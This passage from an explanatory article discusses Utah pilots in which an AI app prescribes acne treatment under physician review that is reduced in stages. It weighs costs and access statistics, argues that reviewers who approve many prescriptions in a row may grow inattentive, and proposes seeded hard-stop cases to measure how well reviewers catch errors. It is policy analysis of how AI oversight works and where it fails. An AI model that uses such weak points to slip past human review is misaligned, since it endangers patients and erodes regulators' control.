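Supporters of the pilots argue that keeping a physician in every case would leave many people without care. According to KDXU, Nolla says that Utah patients wait an average of 61 days to see a dermatologist, 11 counties have none, and only about 10% of the estimated 100,000 Utahns with active acne ever see one. Nolla charges about $5 a month for its app, while HealthDay puts a typical dermatologist visit at $150 to $300. The shortage may get worse. At the announcement of the new pilots, Dan Liljenquist, chief strategy officer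 of the hospital group Intermountain Health, said up to 40% of today's providers may have retired by 2035, according to KPCW.

Michelle Mello has criticized Doctronic's contract. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that she also considers the Utah pilot's safeguards meaningful and thinks the pilot deserves thoughtful consideration given barriers to access such as rural shortages.

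These figures are a good argument for the app but a weaker one for removing review. Patients in stage one already avoid the 61-day wait and the office visit, even though two physicians still approve each prescription. The remaining argument for removing review is the cost of the physicians' time. If a review takes five minutes and a physician costs $150 an hour, two reviews cost $25, or five months of subscription fees. Reviewing 10,000 prescriptions this way takes about 1,670 hours, while having one physician read a 10% sample takes about 83.

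Full review may also protect patients less than it seems to. A physician who approves hundreds of acne prescriptions in a row could become as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, and might do more good reviewing cases where the AI's confidence is low.

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools shouldn't practice medicine on their own and that he doesn't think they can meet the high standards this would require. But keeping human reviewers doesn't guarantee those standards either if the reviewers are unreliable. Utah could measure how many seeded hard stops the physicians catch during stage one, using the same cases as for the AI. A high catch rate would be a reason to keep full review for longer, and a low one a reason to improve the review before relying on it.

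The stages also differ in how much time and work review takes. Moving from stage one to stage two removes the wait for approval and one of the two readings, but a physician still reads every prescription. Most of the remaining reduction comes with stage three, when about 90% of prescriptions get no review unless something goes wrong. The state therefore needs its best evidence on misses before stage three, and an agreement rate from the first 500 patients would still leave rare dangers largely untested.
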